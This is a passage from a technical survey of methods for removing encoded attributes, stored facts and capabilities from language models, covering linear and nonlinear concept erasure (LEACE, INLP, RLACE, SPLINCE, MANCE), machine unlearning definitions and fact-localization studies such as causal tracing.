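# Removing Attributes, Facts and Capabilities from Language Models

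## Three things one might want to remove from a model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and companies use it to build chatbots, hiring tools and research assistants. Training also leaves things in the model that someone later wants to remove, such as a sensitivity to the gender of job applicants, a stranger's private details, or knowledge that would help someone make a poison. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked for ways to remove such things without retraining the model from scratch. They use the words "erasing", "deleting", "forgetting" and "unlearning", often as if these all meant the same task.

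Suppose a developer gets three requests. A client that screens job applications wants its hiring tool to ignore applicants' gender. A private individual wants the developer to remove her birthday from the model. A safety team wants a chemistry assistant to stop planning syntheses of dangerous compounds. To see how much these requests differ, one needs a rough picture of where a model represents attributes, facts and capabilities.

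Training sets the model's weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one use to the next. The model turns each word or piece of a word in a text into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute new vectors from the ones it receives, and the model makes its prediction from the last layer's vectors. The vectors along the way are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the text.

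In the hiring case, information about gender comes from the CV and varies between applicants. The model may infer an applicant's gender and represent it in its activations even if nobody asks it to. Removing the name does not prevent this. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless CVs for jobs advertised in Singapore, making 4,000 variants. The models they tested recovered the applicant's gender, mainly from hobbies and activities, with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980 (F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). The added details were deliberate stereotypes, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so ordinary CVs probably reveal less about gender. The client wants a variable that the model can now read from the CV to become unreadable.

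Researchers test for readability with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the activations alone. They collect activations for texts whose labels they know, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does better than always guessing the most common label, the attribute can be predicted with that kind of probe. Results can differ greatly between kinds of probe. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed gender from a set of word vectors. The accuracy of a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same altered vectors still reached 85.0%.

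Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried two ways of meeting a request like the client's. Telling the model to ignore race and gender worked in simple tests, but when the prompt contained realistic details, such as the company's name or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. They also tried editing the model's activations. They ran the model on texts about men and texts about women, averaged each group's activations at every layer, and took the difference between the averages as the direction in which the model encodes gender. Then, while the model read a CV, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. With this edit and the same one for race, interview rates typically differed by less than 1% and always by less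 than 2.5%.

In those tests the bias favoured women over men and Black over White candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen models, found that the direction of hiring bias has reversed between model generations. A developer who added a fixed bonus for one group would therefore have to recalculate it for each new model, whereas making gender unreadable does not depend on which group the model favours.

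In the birthday example, the information comes from the model instead of the input. When a user asks when the woman was born, the model supplies the date from its weights. Researchers write such an association as a subject, relation and object, which here are the woman, date of birth, and the date. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) explains that the weights are a compressed representation of the training data and hold no separate record that anyone could delete, yet people have recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Deleting the web page that gave the date does not help either, because information about a person can persist in a model's predictions after the data are gone. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) starts from this problem. The aim is to remove only the link between the woman and the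 date. The model may keep her name, and it has to keep its understanding of what a birthday is.

The choice between editing activations and editing weights matters here. Karvonen and Marks left the weights unchanged, so anyone who holds a copy of the model can run it without their edit, and gender is readable again. For this reason, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, do not count interventions at run time as removal of anything the model has learned. This is hardly an objection for the hiring tool, since the client controls how the tool runs and never asked for the model to lose any knowledge. It is a serious objection for the birthday, because the developer has to change the weights to remove the association from every copy. That change can affect the model's behaviour on any text, including text unrelated to the woman.

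In the chemistry case, the safety team wants the model to lose an ability, and there is no single association to delete. Planning a synthesis means working back from a target molecule to materials a chemist can obtain, and a competent planner can do this for molecules that no training text mentions. Even if the developer made the model lose every dangerous recipe in the training data, the model might still work the recipes out from ordinary reactions, which the assistant's legitimate users need. Hiding a variable would be worse than useless. A developer could in principle make it unreadable from the activations whether a compound is dangerous, but that would remove the model's basis for refusing and leave its planning intact.

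### Two lines of research

Work on the first kind of request began with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector so that words with similar uses lie close together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined an embedding trained on Google News articles. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen", but also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They found a direction in the space that captured much of this gender bias, and removed it from the vectors of words that are gender-neutral by definition, such as "nurse", while leaving it in words such as "brother". The bias mattered in practice because engineers were already trying out embeddings for web search and for processing CVs.

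Later work tried to remove attributes from the internal vectors of networks that read whole sentences, where removal proved harder to verify. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against a second model, which was trained to predict the author's demographic group from the classifier's internal vectors. The second model's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same vectors did substantially better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) use no opposing model. They train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses, and repeat the process on what remains until no linear probe succeeds. They gave hiring and loan decisions as reasons for removing attributes. Gender has remained the usual test case, and *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) describes gender bias as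 the most researched social bias in word representations.

The second line of research grew out of a legal right. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October of that year Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results. A trained model is harder to edit in this way than a search index. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang named the problem and set a standard for success. They compare the altered system with a second system trained from scratch on the retain set, which is all the training data except the data to be forgotten, now usually called the forget set. Unlearning is complete if the two systems give the same prediction on every possible input, including inputs where the retrained system is wrong.

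Training usually involves chance, so retraining twice can give two different models. Cao and Yang were content if the unlearned system matched one of those that retraining could have produced. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, prompted by an email from the UK Biobank, a medical database, about participants who had withdrawn their data, put the condition in terms of probability. Let *D* be the training data, *D₋ᵢ* the same data without item *i*, *A* the training procedure and *R* the deletion procedure. Then *R* is a deletion operation if, for every *D* and every *i*,

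*R*(*D*, *A*(*D*), *i*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D₋ᵢ*).

In words, deletion must produce each possible model exactly as often as retraining without the item would.

Retraining always satisfies this definition, but it can take a lot of time and computation. Cao and Yang demonstrated a faster method on Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that took more than a day to retrain but less than a second to unlearn a sample. This was possible because Zozzle learns from counts, such as the number of malicious programs that contain a given feature, and a single program can be subtracted from those counts. Large language models have no comparable shortcut. Training adjusts the same weights repeatedly in response to billions of passages, so one passage's contribution is not a separate term that a developer could subtract.

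Researchers later applied the word "unlearning" well beyond privacy. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, divides the motives into revoking access to private or copyrighted data and correcting a model that has learned something toxic, outdated or dangerous. By then, researchers were trying to make models forget the whole world of Harry Potter, or hazardous knowledge like that tested by the multiple-choice questions in the WMDP benchmark. Nobody can list every text that contributed to such knowledge, and its scope can be unclear. Liu asks, for example, whether unlearning Joe Biden entails unlearning the colour of Biden's cat. The forget and retain sets therefore often contain only examples of what the model should forget and keep. Researchers also often have no retrained model for comparison, so they test how well the unlearned model still answers questions on the subject.

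The original definition also does not fit the developer's three requests well, because it concerns removing data, while the requests concern a fact, a capability and an attribute. Suppose the woman's birthday appears on two web pages and the developer unlearns one of them perfectly. A model retrained without that page would still learn the date from the other, so the unlearned model should know it too. As Liu remarks, a model may do well on the forget set and still have unlearned it exactly. The safety team has the same problem on a larger scale, since a model can learn much of what it needs to plan a synthesis from general chemistry texts that nobody wants to put in a forget set. The hiring tool has no sensible forget set, short of every text that mentions men or women.

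### What "concept" refers to

The two literatures share the phrase "concept erasure", which hides most of these differences. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, define it as the removal of information from a given vector representation. They start with a set of vectors, each with a label such as male or female, and look for a function that changes the vectors so that the labels can't be predicted from them, while preserving as much other information as possible. A concept in this sense is in effect a column of labels. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) traces the notion to Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist who describes concepts in geometrical terms.

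Elsewhere, "concept" covers much more. Liu treats forgetting concepts as one form of unlearning, and lists Harry Potter under "concept/knowledge unlearning". For Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of image generators, a concept is something a model can depict: the Eiffel Tower, the style of Van Gogh, nudity, even freedom. Unlike Liu's survey, theirs separates concept erasure from machine unlearning, because erasure suppresses a meaning without undoing the influence of particular training samples. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, use "concept erasure" both for methods that keep a classifier from detecting an attribute, including the 2022 method, and for methods that remove specific pieces of knowledge. In their own experiments, however, a concept is a logical clause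 that a small network has learned to recognise.

The confusion can do harm when someone applies a result about one kind of removal to another. *LEACE* (2023), a method from fairness research, "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", but this does not prove that one can remove the Harry Potter books from a model. If a developer applied such a method with passages labelled by whether they come from the novels, linear probes could no longer detect from the activations whether the input was one of those passages, but the weights would hold the plots, names and spells exactly as before.

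An attribute is a property of the input that someone can read from the activations, such as an applicant's gender. It is called a concept in the erasure literature. A fact is a single association stored in the model's weights, such as the one between a person and her birthday. A capability, or skill, is the ability to perform a family of tasks, including tasks that never came up in training. A topic, such as Harry Potter, includes many facts and some skills.

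Attribute erasure means editing activations so that a chosen class of probes can no longer predict the attribute. If no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than a constant guess, the attribute is linearly guarded, a term from Ravfogel et al. (2020). Unlearning, strictly, means changing a trained model so that it loses the effect of certain data, though many authors also use the word for the loss of certain knowledge or behaviour. Suppression means that the model stops showing knowledge or a skill that its weights still hold.

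Relearning, the return of lost knowledge or skills after further training, can reveal suppression. Kodama and colleagues found a clear example in two-layer networks, which are far simpler than any language model. They made the networks lose a clause by reversing the weight change that learning it produces, then trained them only on other clauses. In 83% of the runs, the networks recognised the lost clause again within 60 rounds of training.

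## Erasing an encoded attribute

To make gender unreadable in the hiring tool, the developer collects CVs labelled by gender and picks a layer of the model. A CV drawn at random has an activation vector *X* at that layer and a gender label *Z*. A probe can predict *Z* from *X* because the two vary together. The developer looks for a function *r* that turns each activation vector *x* into an edited vector *r*(*x*), which the later layers receive instead. The edited vectors should hide gender from the chosen class of probes but otherwise stay close to the originals, because they carry the rest of the tool's information about the applicant.

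A linear probe's output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, plus a constant. A loss function measures how badly this output fits the true label, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss. If all the weights are zero, the probe makes a constant guess, giving the same output for every CV. Linear guardedness means that no choice of weights gives a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss function, meaning one where the loss for the average of two outputs is never greater than the average of their losses. Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, uses a convex loss.

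### Equal averages

Nobody could check this definition by trying out probes, since there are infinitely many of them. *LEACE*, whose name is short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that the definition is equivalent to conditions that anyone can compute from labelled examples:

*Z* is linearly guarded ⇔ E[*X* | *Z* = *i*] = E[*X*] for every class *i* ⇔ Cov(*X*, *Z*) = 0.

No linear probe works if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. The class averages are equal if and only if no entry in the vector correlates with the label. The second equivalence follows from simple algebra. Let *Zᵢ* be 1 for members of class *i* and 0 for everyone else. The covariance of *Zᵢ* with any entry *Xⱼ* is P(*Z* = *i*) × (E[*Xⱼ* | *Z* = *i*] − E[*Xⱼ*]), which is zero only if the class average equals the overall average.

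For the first equivalence, suppose the class averages are equal. For any linear probe, replacing every vector with the average of its class cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex (this is Jensen's inequality). Since all the classes share one average, the probe then gives the same output for every text. The original probe therefore did no better than this constant guess, and so no better than the best constant guess.

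The other direction starts from the assumption that no linear probe beats the best constant guess. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and the loss of logistic regression, the best constant guess gives every text the probability *p* = P(*Z* = 1). If no weights can improve on this, then a tiny change of the weights away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights must be zero. That derivative is

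E[(*p* − *Z*)*X*] = *p*E[*X*] − E[*ZX*] = −Cov(*X*, *Z*),

so the covariance is zero. If women's and men's average vectors differed at all, a probe could gain something by leaning slightly in the direction of the difference.

The theorem also implies that after erasure, every linear score has the same average for women as for men. This holds only for averages over all applicants together, so it is a weaker guarantee of fairness than it sounds.

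### The smallest sufficient edit

*LEACE* uses an edit of the form *r*(*x*) = *Px* + *b*, where *P* is a matrix and *b* is a constant vector. This edit changes the covariance with the label from Cov(*X*, *Z*) to *P*Cov(*X*, *Z*), so it guards the attribute exactly when *P* maps Cov(*X*, *Z*) to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which removes all the information in *x*. Among the edits that guard the attribute, the method uses the one with the smallest mean squared change, E‖*r*(*X*) − *X*‖².

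The first step is to whiten the data *X*, which means subtracting its mean *μ* and multiplying by *W* = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of *X*. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. If *c* is the covariance of *X* with a two-class label, the covariance of the whitened data with the label is *Wc*. After rotating the axes so that the first one points along *Wc*, only the first coordinate correlates with the label, and it is uncorrelated with all the others.

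Each number in the original vector is a weighted sum of these whitened coordinates, and a linear edit changes the weights. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is simply the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Guarding the attribute requires a weight of zero on the first coordinate. It requires nothing of the other weights, so the cheapest edit leaves them alone. One therefore deletes the first coordinate and undoes the whitening:

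*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁻¹Π*W*(*x* − *μ*),

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the direction *Wc*. With *k* classes, Π projects onto a space of at most *k* − 1 dimensions. If the data do not vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse. The same formula also gives the smallest edit under every other way of weighting the squared distances, so nothing hangs on the choice of the ordinary one.

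For two classes the formula simplifies to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *c* · *cᵀ*Σ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*) / (*cᵀ*Σ⁻¹*c*).

The quantity *cᵀ*Σ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*) is the best linear prediction of how far the label is from its average. The eraser computes this prediction and subtracts from each number in the vector the amount that number tends to change with it.

A small example shows the effect. Let the labels +1 and −1 be equally likely, and let *X* consist of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with average zero. Let its covariance matrix be [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and its covariance with the label (1, 0). The average vector is then (1, 0) for one class and (−1, 0) for the other. The best linear guess at the label is (2*x*₁ − *x*₂)/3. It uses *x*₂, which has no correlation with the label, because *x*₂ shares some of the noise in *x*₁ and subtracting it makes the guess cleaner. The denominator *cᵀ*Σ⁻¹*c* is 2/3, so the eraser subtracts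 *x*₁ − *x*₂/2 from the first number and nothing from the second:

(*x*₁, *x*₂) → (*x*₂/2, *x*₂).

Neither of the new numbers correlates with the label. The mean squared change is E[(*x*₁ − *x*₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The more obvious edit is an orthogonal projection, which sets *x*₁ to zero and gives (0, *x*₂). It guards the label just as well, but it changes the data by E[*x*₁²] = 2. The eraser changes the data less because it replaces *x*₁ with the best estimate of *x*₁ from *x*₂, instead of with zero. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint edit of the hiring models also gives both groups the same average. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that projecting out the difference between the averages is the optimal edit if the data are already white. Real activations are far from white, so the projection changes them more than necessary.

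### Why earlier methods removed more or took longer

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which projects out the direction of one linear probe after another. Its weakness is that the best probe's direction is generally not the one that has to be removed. In the example, the best least-squares probe has weights proportional to (2, −1), whereas the covariance with the label is (1, 0). Projecting out (2, −1) leaves one combination of the two numbers, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, which still has a covariance of 1 with the label. A second round removes that combination too, leaving nothing of the vector. The mean squared change is then 4, the total variance of the data.

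In a larger space, INLP leaves some information intact but can remove more dimensions than necessary. *LEACE* compares the methods on the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, with 18 parts of speech as the classes. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear probe still did better than guessing the most common class. The closed formula removed only 17 dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the repeated rounds in 2022 with a game between two players, a method called RLACE. One player picks the weights *θ* of a linear probe so as to lower the loss. The other picks an orthogonal projection *P*, which removes a fixed number of dimensions, so as to raise it:

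min over *θ*, max over *P*, of the sum of ℓ(*yₙ*, *θᵀPxₙ*) over all examples *n*.

Here *xₙ* and *yₙ* are an example's vector and label, and ℓ is the loss. The projection is chosen against the best probe that could be trained after it is applied, so it does not merely remove the direction that suits one particular probe. For linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which removes the covariance direction. For classification, no formula is known. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the method also allows all such averages. It then alternates between small updates to the probe and to the projection.

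Removing one direction is often enough to erase an attribute. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applies RLACE and INLP to another attribute, whether an answer is correct, in five language models. It measures erasure by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. AUC was between 0.77 and 0.94 before erasure. Removing one direction with RLACE lowered it to between 0.48 and 0.51, while 32 rounds of INLP lowered it to between 0.58 and 0.75.

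RLACE is slow and limited to orthogonal projections. When used to erase gender from BERT's activations, it reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to near chance with a small edit, but the closed formula reduced it to exactly chance and ran about a hundred times faster.

### The biographies experiment

The gender test used Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. *LEACE* takes one vector per biography from BERT's last layer and erases gender from it. Logistic regression could then predict gender only at chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts profession from the same vectors fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%.

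The experiment also measured gender bias in the profession classifier by comparing its true-positive rates for women and men in each profession. If the classifier recognises 80% of female nurses and 60% of male nurses, the true-positive rates are 0.8 and 0.6, and the gap for nursing is 0.2. *LEACE* combines the gaps for all professions by squaring them, averaging and taking the square root. Erasure reduced this figure from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392.

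But refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158, which undid more than half of the improvement in fairness, even though gender was still linearly guarded. Accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, to 78.1%.

This can happen because linear guardedness makes the average score of all women equal to that of all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within one profession. Suppose that 60% of the women in a dataset and 20% of the men are nurses, and that being a nurse raises a linear "nurse score" by one point for both. If gender had no other effect on the score, women would average 0.4 points more than men because a larger share of them are nurses. Guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so the score has to be 0.4 points lower for a female nurse than for a male nurse. A classifier with a single cut-off will then miss more of the female nurses.

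Refitting has a second effect. The new classifier is trained only for accuracy, so it uses any information about professions that survived the edit, including features that differ between women and men in the same profession. The edit removed one direction, calculated from everyone together, and other directions can still separate women from men within a profession such as nursing. *LEACE* reports the larger gap without analysing it, so this explanation is an inference, but recent mathematical work supports it.

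### Leakage within a task class

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the conflict is unavoidable. Let *T* be the label for the task, such as nurse or not, with *q* = P(*T* = 1). Let *c*₀ and *c*₁ be the covariance of *X* with the attribute *Z* inside each task class, *m*₀ and *m*₁ the average vectors of the two task classes, and *ρ*₀ and *ρ*₁ the share of each class with *Z* = 1. Then

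Cov(*X*, *Z*) = (1 − *q*)*c*₀ + *qc*₁ + *q*(1 − *q*)(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₀)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

The first two terms come from differences between women and men of the same profession. The last comes from differences between professions, because nurses have different vectors from other people and are more often women. Global erasure sets the left side to zero. If gender and profession are associated and the edited vectors still distinguish the professions linearly, the last term is not zero, so the first two must cancel it. Gender must therefore remain linearly readable within at least one profession.

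Their main test uses medical images, with vectors from image models instead of language models. Hospitals may want to share such vectors to let others train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have had a chest tube. In 19,237 chest radiographs from a New Zealand hospital, about 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without. After erasure with the LEACE formula, a linear probe for the tube scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, chance level, on the data used to fit the eraser. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis and could choose between logistic regression and a small neural network reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before erasure. With logistic regression alone, the attacker reached 0.606.

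Part of this could be estimation error, since the eraser had never seen the test images. To check, He and colleagues fitted the eraser directly to the vectors the hospital would release. Logistic regression still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. The linear leakage is small but real, and most of the attacker's success came from the neural network.

The erasure also made the vectors less useful to a linear detector. Its AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, mostly because treated cases became harder to tell from healthy patients. He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, which removes the covariance with the attribute inside each task class and leaves the part that comes from the task itself. With TC-LEACE, the linear detector scored 0.865, and the attacker did about as well as before, at 0.767. The variant deliberately gives up global guardedness, so a linear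 probe can again use the diagnosis encoded in the vectors to guess whether a patient has a tube. A hospital that has already agreed to share the diagnosis may accept that. It would be a strange choice for the hiring tool if the model's task is to imitate past decisions that favoured one gender.

The importance of these effects depends on how strongly the task and attribute are associated. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, most of which were weakly associated. The average loss for linear detectors was small, and TC-LEACE's advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

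### Keeping what the task needs

A different response is to keep global guardedness and use the remaining freedom to protect the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the condition that the edit must leave the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. The method is now called SPLINCE. In the two-number example, suppose that the covariance with the task label is (1, 1). The LEACE edit, (*x*₂/2, *x*₂), reduces it to (1/2, 1). SPLINCE gives (*x*₂, *x*₂), which keeps it at (1, 1) and still has no covariance with the attribute. The SPLINCE edit is larger, with a mean squared change of 2 instead of 1.5. The condition cannot be met if the vectors' covariances with the task and with the attribute point in the same direction.

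This may make no difference if someone refits the classifier afterwards. Holsteg and colleagues prove that two projections which remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if one then trains a linear classifier to its optimum without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because the classifier can undo any difference between the two edits. SPLINCE can therefore help only if the classifier is trained with such a penalty or if nobody retrains the layer that reads the vectors. The second case is usual for language models, since retraining their last layer takes a lot of data and computation.

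The results there are good but uneven. Holsteg and colleagues gave Meta's Llama models sentences about people in various jobs and measured what made the models continue with "he" instead of "she". Some job titles state a gender, as "waitress" does, and others, such as "plumber", only suggest one by stereotype. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a one-unit rise in a job's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and a one-unit rise in its factual score multiplied them by 15.71. After editing with either LEACE or SPLINCE, the stereotype figure was slightly below 1, where 1 means no effect. The factual figure fell to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE, so the model relied on the facts more than before. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the factual figure fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers,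 and Holsteg and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance is best.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, first transform the vectors so that attribute and task depend less on the same information, then apply an existing eraser. This raised accuracy for the worst-performing combination of task class and attribute by an average of 21.89 points, with a similar level of leakage. The equation above still applies to all of these methods. SPLINCE, for example, preserves the linear task signal by design, so it leaves the attribute readable within a task class whenever task and attribute are associated.

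### Probes that are not linear

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. If the vectors of one group lie close to the average and those of the other lie far from it on both sides, no linear probe can separate them, but a probe that measures distance from the average can. This matters in practice for a language model because the layers that process the edited activations are also nonlinear.

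Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how well nonlinear probes recover erased attributes. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 language models and separately erased gender, whether a response is safe, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After LEACE, a small neural network still did 18 to 19 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label, averaged over the 39 combinations of model and attribute. The results differed greatly between attributes, and linear erasure was already sufficient for sycophancy.

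Their own method trains a small neural network to predict the attribute, then moves each activation vector in the direction that most weakens the prediction. It moves the vector only in directions in which the activations of ordinary texts vary near that point, estimated from its nearest neighbours, and caps the length of each step. Every eight rounds it trains a new network to find what the previous one missed. The strongest version, MANCE++, first uses LEACE to remove the differences between the class averages, then removes the largest difference in how the two classes spread around those averages.

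To compare methods fairly, Avitan and colleagues limited how much accuracy each could lose on a second attribute, such as profession when the target was gender. With a limit of one percentage point, the neural probe's advantage after MANCE++ averaged 1.6 points, and with looser limits it was almost zero. These averages exclude the few combinations in which the method could not stay within the limit. Gender was the hardest attribute to erase because it is closely tied to profession. MANCE++ brought the probe to chance on gender in only 3 of the 13 models with the one-point limit, and in 12 with a five-point limit. A version that could move vectors in any direction left an advantage of 6 to 10 points, which suggests that MANCE++ works mainly because it is restricted to natural directions.

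*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduced the best earlier method, which gradually reduces a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships. Akbari and colleagues found that protecting against nonlinear probes loses less of the useful information in more capable models, whose activations separate different attributes better. In Avitan and colleagues' comparison, the method left an average advantage of 2.7 to 4.3 points and did not reach chance on gender in any model at the one-point or five-point limit.

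*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) uses a pair of networks. An encoder compresses each activation vector into a new one, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from the new vector and the attribute's label. When the attribute is gender, the label already supplies it to the decoder, so the new vector doesn't have to encode it, and a penalty on statistical dependence pushes the encoder to leave it out. On the BERT biographies, gender accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly chance, with profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of gender accuracy, Akbari and colleagues' method had a profession accuracy of 56% without using the profession labels and 61% with them.

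Simai and colleagues also prove that if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the new vectors are statistically independent of the attribute, then no probe of any kind can recover the attribute and everything else is preserved. The proof assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the attribute, which is false for biographies, where profession and gender are correlated. Training on a finite sample also may not achieve perfect reconstruction and independence. Even if it did, gender would still leak within a profession. He and colleagues extend their impossibility result to nonlinear methods, showing that if the edited vectors are fully independent of gender but still informative about profession, they must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession.

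A claim of nonlinear erasure currently shows only that the probes someone tried failed to recover the attribute. Avitan and colleagues tested with a new two-layer network, and a different network might recover more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely open, and *LEACE* conjectures that it has no tractable solution without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. An attribute could in principle be encrypted in the activations, and finding it, let alone removing it without damage, would then require breaking the encryption.

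### Why a formula is possible

Linear erasure avoids these difficulties. The labels on the CVs are enough to estimate the averages and covariances used in the formula. The edit applies to the activations at a chosen layer, so nobody has to search the weights for the place where the model infers gender from a hobby. Comparing the class averages after the edit gives an exact test of success. The difference is zero on the data used to fit the eraser, but a small difference remains on new CVs because the estimates are imperfect. When the attribute's signal is strong compared with this estimation error, the squared difference in whitened coordinates is proportional to the number of entries in each activation vector divided by the number of labelled examples, so more labels reduce it.

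The formula is valid only for the model that produced the activations. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes how a network that compresses and transmits data can move private information into directions the eraser leaves unchanged if training continues after the eraser is fitted. The paper's remedy is to recalculate the eraser every five passes through the training data. A developer who updates the hiring model likewise has to run the labelled CVs through it again and compute a new edit.

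## Deleting a stored fact

A model holds a fact if it completes a text about the subject and the relation with the right object. For example, GPT-2 continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The woman's birthday is stored in the weights even when the prompt doesn't name her, whereas the hiring tool has a gender to erase only when it is given a CV.

To delete it, the developer would like to know which of the weights hold the date.

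### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a GPT-style model has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looks for the parts that matter in recalling a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run records all the activations. The second adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third adds the same noise but restores one of the recorded activations. If the correct answer, "Seattle", becomes more probable again, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

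They did this for 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that position the MLPs contributed much more than attention (6.6 points against 1.6 at their peaks), while attention mattered more in the late layers, at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs add to the subject's vector what the model stores about the Space Needle, including its city. They proposed that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the object.

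If this is right, edits should work best in the layer where tracing locates the fact, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that they did not for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, which the standard methods edit, but the edits worked anyway. Edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96%. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

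The account of recall may still be correct, because an edit can insert a new answer anywhere before the model makes its prediction, without changing the place where the old answer came from. This is a problem for deletion, since an edit that changes the model's answer may leave the original association in the weights.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, so nobody can check directly whether a method changed the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by building models in which they chose the location beforehand. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on texts about 1,200 invented people and their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights. Texts about a group could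 change only that group's weights, while ordinary texts could change all the eligible weights. Three groups served as the forget set and three as the retain set.

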